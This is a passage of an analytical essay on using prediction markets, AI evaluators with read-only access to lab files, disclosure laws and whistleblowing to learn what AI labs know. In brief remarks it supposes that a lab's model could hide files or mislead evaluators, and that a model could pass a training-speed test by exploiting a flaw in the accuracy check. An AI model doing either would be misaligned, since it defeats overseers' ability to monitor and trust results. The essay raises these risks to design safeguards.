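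*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, by the economists Dai, Jia and Yu, measures this kind of manipulation in about 16,000 Polymarket contracts on whether Bitcoin would finish a five-minute period at or above its starting price. The contracts settled on an average across several exchanges, but that average closely followed the price on Binance, the largest. A trader who held Up shares could therefore buy Bitcoin there in the last few seconds to try to make the shares pay out.

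After Polymarket launched the contracts in February 2026, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance in the last ten seconds of each period rose by about 50 percent. The increase was almost four times as large when the contract's odds were close to even just before the period ended, which is when pushing the price is most likely to change the result. In those close cases, about a quarter of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas real news about Bitcoin would have had a more lasting effect.

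The researchers then picked out the 10 percent of periods with the most unusual late trading. When that trading went against a favourite with at least a 90 percent chance, the favourite lost 34 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent in normal periods. Part of this difference is expected, because heavy selling lowers the price whatever the seller's motive.

The researchers attributed $8.2 million of profit in the suspicious periods to 821 accounts, and estimated that ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. The accounts broke even the rest of the time, but so would traders who had just been lucky in the suspicious periods. Castro (2026) notes in *Polymarket's Five-Minute Markets Open to Manipulation, Paper Finds* that the study did not link the Binance trades to the winning accounts or prove intent.

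A change in the settlement rule provides better evidence. In August 2026 Polymarket began to settle the contracts on an average price, which from 14 August covered the last 60 seconds. This reduced the effect of a price push in the last ten seconds to about a sixth of what it had been. The unusual late trading largely disappeared, and the remaining pushes no longer changed the winner more often than normal. The same method had identified 921 accounts with $7.4 million of profit in suspicious periods during the 79 days before the change, and those accounts made $8,000 over the next 79 days.

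Arena's scores already combine votes from days or weeks, so a last-minute push should move them much less than it moved Bitcoin's price. But the leading models are often nearly tied, and the Bitcoin traders pushed hardest when the result was close. Averaging Arena's scores over a month would make a burst of votes or a lucky start less likely to decide a contract. But it would do little to stop a lab from winning by releasing a stronger model at the beginning of the month, or from choosing the version voters like best.

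## Proposals for bringing lab knowledge into public forecasts

Exchanges list the leaderboard contracts because people enjoy betting on them, but few cover what an official would most want to know. Some writers therefore want sponsors to pay for better markets. The economist Jason Abaluck would instead have AI systems that can read a lab's files make the forecasts.

### Markets as a window into the labs

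*How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?*, a short post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, argues that markets would help the public and policymakers stay aware of what is happening inside the labs. Its reason is that markets combine public information and also draw out what insiders know. As a precedent, it cites Joe Biden's replacement as a presidential candidate in 2024, which it attributes partly to movements in market prices.

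That precedent is weaker than it looks, because voters had watched Biden debate and could judge for themselves whether the falling price made sense. The public would have only the market price to go on when the question is about an unreleased model.

The post also lists several worries. Some secrets are dangerous to reveal, and people who expect leaks may change their behaviour for the worse. The markets might lack liquidity. Labs have better information than other traders and better AI to trade with, so the markets could make them even richer.

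Any market that reveals lab secrets through insider trading must pay the insiders, and that money comes from other traders unless a sponsor covers the cost. A lab that trades for its own profit is a bigger problem than an employee who does, because the lab can also delay a release or a test to win its bet.

The author also asks how markets would work if traders expect extinction, the loss of their property or very strange interest rates. Suppose a trader sees a 30 percent chance that AI will soon start improving itself without human help, and thinks that in half of those cases her winnings would be useless by the time they arrived. A Yes share is then worth only 15 cents to her. On a contract about human extinction, Yes buyers could never collect, so the price would stay near zero whatever people believed.

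A rise in the price can still be informative, because a trader who expects others to become alarmed next month can buy now and sell to them then. But an official couldn't read the price as a probability, and the error would be largest for the most dangerous events.

### Who pays the subsidy

*Proposal liquid prediction markets for AI forecasting* describes a cheap version of the plan, in which a sponsor could support ten AI markets on Polymarket for six months with $55,000, or about $30 a day each. Polymarket would pay the money to traders who keep competitive bids and offers in the order book. When the proposal was written, the exchange was spending about $17,000 a day on such rewards, with individual markets receiving from $1 to $5,000 a day. The author trades on Polymarket and would gain from the subsidies, but offered to stay out of the subsidised markets.

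One of the author's examples was the contract on whether AI would win a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal in 2025, which was getting a subsidy of only $5 a day. Its settlement rule did not count the gold-medal scores of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A larger subsidy would have made the price more precise, but the contract would still have excluded those scores.

The author expects liquidity providers to be fairly safe, because the chance of a major AI event a year away changes little from day to day. But if a provider sells an insider 1,000 Yes shares at 10 cents each and the event happens, the provider loses $900, which equals the market's entire reward for a month.

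In *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh (2026) want AI labs, large technology companies and donors to fund markets on a larger scale. A funder could stake its own money on both sides of a contract, but it might lose that money to better-informed traders. Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh prefer sponsorship, in which the funder pays other people to post orders and take that risk, but they don't know how large the payments would have to be.

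Many of the proposed contracts concern jobs. Traders would bet on employment or wages in a given occupation one, two or five years ahead, and the bets would be settled using official American statistics, which cover about 830 occupations. Other contracts would cover what AI can do, such as its score on a reasoning test. Prices that implied rapid gains in capability but little change in employment would suggest that traders expected businesses to adopt AI slowly.

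The job contracts could help a student choose a career or a government plan retraining. They are much less suited to revealing lab secrets, because a researcher who has seen a new model has no special knowledge of how many bookkeepers will have jobs in 2031. Fradkin and colleagues also set four tests for a good contract: people can check the outcome, the data will keep appearing in the same form, no trader can easily change the result, and enough people care. They say that any contract that depends on one company's voluntary disclosure fails the second test. Contracts on most of what a lab keeps secret would depend on such disclosure.

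Contracts on capabilities would come closer, but an insider would still need enough profit to justify the risk. For the employee in the earlier example, the expected cost of being caught was $30,000. For her to earn that much by moving a price from 10 to 90 cents, a sponsor using Hanson's market maker would have to risk about $31,400 on a single contract. With the $5,500 per market in the cheaper plan, she could earn at most about $5,200. A sponsor could afford the larger sum, but would in effect be paying her to break her promise to her employer.

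### What a payment in five years is worth

Long contracts have another cost. Fradkin and colleagues point out that traders need to earn at least the return on a safe investment, or they will put their money elsewhere. If that return is r a year, a dollar that arrives in T years is worth

d = 1 / (1 + r)^T

today. At 4 percent, a dollar in five years is worth 82 cents.

A trader who thinks an event has probability p should therefore buy Yes only when it costs less than d × p. She should buy No only when it costs less than d × (1 − p), or equivalently when Yes costs more than 1 − d × (1 − p). If the price of Yes is between these two limits, she does better by keeping her money in the bank. The table shows the limits for p = 10 percent.

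| Time until payment | Value of $1 today | Buys Yes below | Buys No when Yes is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 96 cents | 9.6 cents | 13.5 cents |
| 2 years | 92 cents | 9.2 cents | 16.8 cents |
| 5 years | 82 cents | 8.2 cents | 26.0 cents |

A five-year contract could stay at 25 cents even if every trader thought the chance was 10 percent. An official would see a risk two and a half times as high as any trader believed, and nobody would have a reason to correct the price. If traders expected AI to push interest rates to 20 percent, a dollar paid in five years would be worth 40 cents today, and the price could fall anywhere within a 60-cent range without giving anyone a reason to correct it.

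An exchange could fix most of this by paying interest on the money it holds for traders. The delay matters less to an insider who expects news within weeks, since she can sell her shares when the news comes out. The wait mainly discourages the patient outsiders who would otherwise keep the price sensible.

### What AI forecasters get from public information

Sponsors may no longer need a crowd of traders to make sense of public information. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest in which ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by an average of only 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals in the 2026 contest still beat every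 individual AI forecaster.

A separate benchmark gave a similar result. According to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI systems had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters. But *The copier line*, an analysis of the same benchmark, found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the market price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably did better.

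If cheap AI systems can read the public record about as well as professionals, a sponsor gains less from paying human traders to do the same. The best remaining reason to subsidise a market on lab secrets is to attract people with private information, but their employers forbid them to trade.

An AI system can match professional forecasters and still miss clues in the public record, because people may overlook the same clues. Neither Metaculus forecasters nor Claude expected the Riemann hypothesis to be proved so soon, although they could have read the papers that pointed towards faster progress.

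### AI forecasters inside the labs

Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes giving AI forecasters read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading lab. A government agency or its contractor would run several of these forecasters, which he calls evaluators. Each would separately estimate the chance of specific disasters within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months.

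The estimates would assume that the lab continues its current or planned work. Otherwise, an evaluator that factored in the chance of regulators stopping a dangerous project could report a low risk, and the regulators could then decide not to stop it because the reported risk was low.

Abaluck wants each forecast to be as precise as a contract on Polymarket or Kalshi. In his example, OpenAI releases GPT-7 before June 2028 without stronger safeguards against biological misuse. The evaluators would estimate the chance that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people worldwide by June 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial contributing cause. The condition about GPT-7's role would fail Fradkin and colleagues' first test, because nobody can directly observe what caused an event. No money depends on the answer, but the forecast would still be hard to score for the same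 reason.

If the estimated risk crossed a set threshold, regulators would step in, most naturally by pausing the development of more advanced models. Human auditors would then examine the lab. Work could resume once the estimated risk of resuming had stayed lower for a fixed period. The lab would have to improve its safeguards or change its plans to lower that estimate, because waiting alone would not be enough.

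Abaluck says a risk of extinction above 10 percent within a year would demand immediate action, but he leaves the thresholds for later study. He suggests regulators could act on the highest of several risks, but this rule could cause many false alarms. If evaluators track ten risks, and each estimate has a 1 percent chance per month of crossing its threshold by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken pause within a year is about 70 percent, assuming the errors are independent. Requiring several evaluators to agree would help only if they didn't make the same mistakes.

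Nobody can check a forecast of extinction against past cases, so Abaluck would test the evaluators on more frequent events and let them trigger regulation only after they had done well against human forecasters. The evaluators would forecast model release dates, the benchmark scores of unreleased models, changes in company valuations, and steps towards danger, such as how well a model helps with laboratory work in biology or persuades people to buy a product. Until the evaluators matched the best human forecasters, those forecasters would also supply estimates, though less often.

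Forecasting release dates would be too easy a test. An evaluator that finds the launch calendar in a lab's files can beat every outside forecaster without being any better at judging the risk of a pandemic. Forecasting the steps towards danger is a better test. If an evaluator gave a 10 percent chance to each of fifty independent events whose true chance was 2 percent, it would expect five to happen, but only about one would. That gap would usually be enough to expose the error. But accuracy on small steps might not carry over to a disaster unlike anything before it.

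Abaluck's design does better on the five conditions than either kind of market. The agency can ask about any event it can describe, even if few people would bet on it. Employees don't have to risk their jobs, and there are no noise traders to obscure the estimate. An evaluator could also start forecasting while a model was still in training. With access to the notes behind the Riemann proof, it could have followed that work for weeks, whereas an employee who waited for the finished proof had at most five days to trade.

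But a lab, or one of its models, could hide files or try to mislead the evaluators. Abaluck proposes penalties for concealment, regular audits of what the evaluators receive, and several evaluators of different origins whose identities the labs don't know. To protect trade secrets, the evaluators would run on isolated computers and output only probabilities, with sealed explanations for the regulator. He doesn't specify whether the public would see the probabilities. If not, the system could warn a government but not inform anyone else's forecasts.

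Human inspectors could do some of the same work. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* bases its proposal on bank regulation. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest American bank groups. Inspectors can ask managers questions, which an evaluator limited to reading files can't do. But staff can still keep a secret by talking in person, and inspectors may go easy on a company that could later hire them. According to the essay, inspectors would have little interest in training algorithms. That could be a serious omission for forecasting capabilities, since a better training method may appear in the code long before it affects anything else.

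A draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, resembles this human version. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

### Mandatory disclosure and whistleblowing

The simplest alternative is to make labs tell the government what they know. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on advanced AI, already requires large developers to disclose some of it.

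| Information | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of a new model's catastrophic risks | By the model's release | The public, with redactions |
| Summary of risks from using models internally | Normally every three months | The state's emergency office, in confidence |
| Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | The state's emergency office, in confidence |

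The public therefore gets no lead time from the first duty and no information from the other two. An earlier draft of the law would have made the internal assessments public, but lawmakers removed that requirement, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025). The emergency office should still learn of a dangerous internal model within about three months of the lab's assessment, whether or not anyone bets on it. The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis poses no such risk, so Anthropic would probably have had no duty to report it.

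New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In November 2026 California's government recommended going further, with proposals that include compulsory independent testing during training as well as before release (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, Governor of California, 2026). At the federal level, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have promised to hire an outside auditor by 31 December. The promise is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

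An employee can also report a danger directly. She can explain what she saw and answer questions, so an official learns far more from her than from a 20-cent price rise. The California law protects her if she reports a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law to a manager with authority over the problem, the state's Attorney General or a federal authority, but it doesn't cover reports to journalists. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the protection, and Winshell (2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*) reported that late changes had narrowed who qualifies.

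Federal protection has more gaps. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that most whistleblower laws for private employees cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, while many serious AI risks are still legal. A Senate bill would protect reports of any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. In June 2026 its sponsor offered nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

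Company policy can undo much of this. In 2024 a departing OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, put nearly $2 million of shares at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after the press reported it.

When an employee recognises a danger, a protected report is better than a bet in almost every way. She can make the report as soon as she knows, without needing a contract or counterparty or having to profit from a secret. A market could help when the news is important but not clearly dangerous, as with the Riemann proof, or when officials receive a warning and don't make it public.

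### A contract on faster AI training

A market on lab secrets still needs a question that it can settle. Abaluck describes a useful starting point, a test in which Anthropic asked its model Claude Mythos Preview to speed up code that trains a small neural network. The model made the training about 52 times faster, compared with 4 times for a skilled person. A harder version of this test would help show how close AI is to improving AI. A lab that could make its own training runs three times faster would gain as much as by tripling its stock of chips.

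The contract below uses such a test. An exchange could list it once the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, agrees to run the test and publish the result.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Question | Can an AI model, working alone, make a standard training job at least three times faster? |
| Threshold | The model has 48 hours to improve the fastest public code for training a language model with one billion parameters. The new code must reach the same accuracy on the same chips in a third of the time, in at least two of three attempts. |
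| Source | A result published by CAISI, which chooses the exact task and keeps it secret until the test |
| Date | CAISI completes the tests by 30 June 2027 and publishes by 31 July 2027. |
| Unreleased models | They count in full. CAISI does not have to name the model or its developer, or describe the method. |
| Missing models | If no model passes, No wins only if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each certified that CAISI tested the strongest model their staff use. Otherwise, or if CAISI publishes nothing, the exchange refunds every trade. |

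California's law makes it easier to include unreleased models. Giving a model to someone mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it under the law, so a lab could send a secret model to CAISI without triggering the public report required at release.

The refund rule avoids the Olympiad contract's mistake, but it changes the meaning of the price. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model passes, a 30 percent chance that all three labs certify and no model passes, and a 60 percent chance of a refund. The fair price of Yes is then

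10 / (10 + 30) = 25 cents,

and an official who read it as a 25 percent chance would be badly wrong. A second contract, on whether the exchange will pay out instead of refunding, should trade at 40 cents. Multiplying the two prices gives the correct 10 percent. Both markets would need enough traders to be accurate, which doubles the sponsor's problem.

A lab could also defeat the contract by withholding its best model from CAISI. If no other model passed, the exchange would refund the trades, and an employee who had correctly bet on Yes would earn nothing. She would have less reason to trade the more determined her employer was to hide the result. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators could test the model anyway, but then they wouldn't need a market to learn the answer.

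Models might also pass by cheating, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the accuracy check, so CAISI's staff would have to inspect the winning code before publishing. They would know the result up to a month before most traders, or longer if a model passed early, so the exchange would have to bar them from betting. The contract would also not measure a jump in any other ability, even one as large as the Riemann proof.

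The possible lead time depends on who trades. An employee who saw her lab's model pass a similar test in February could move the price five months before the contract settled. If she followed her employer's rules and didn't trade, the price might barely change until CAISI published in July, when the lab could already have been using the faster method for half a year.
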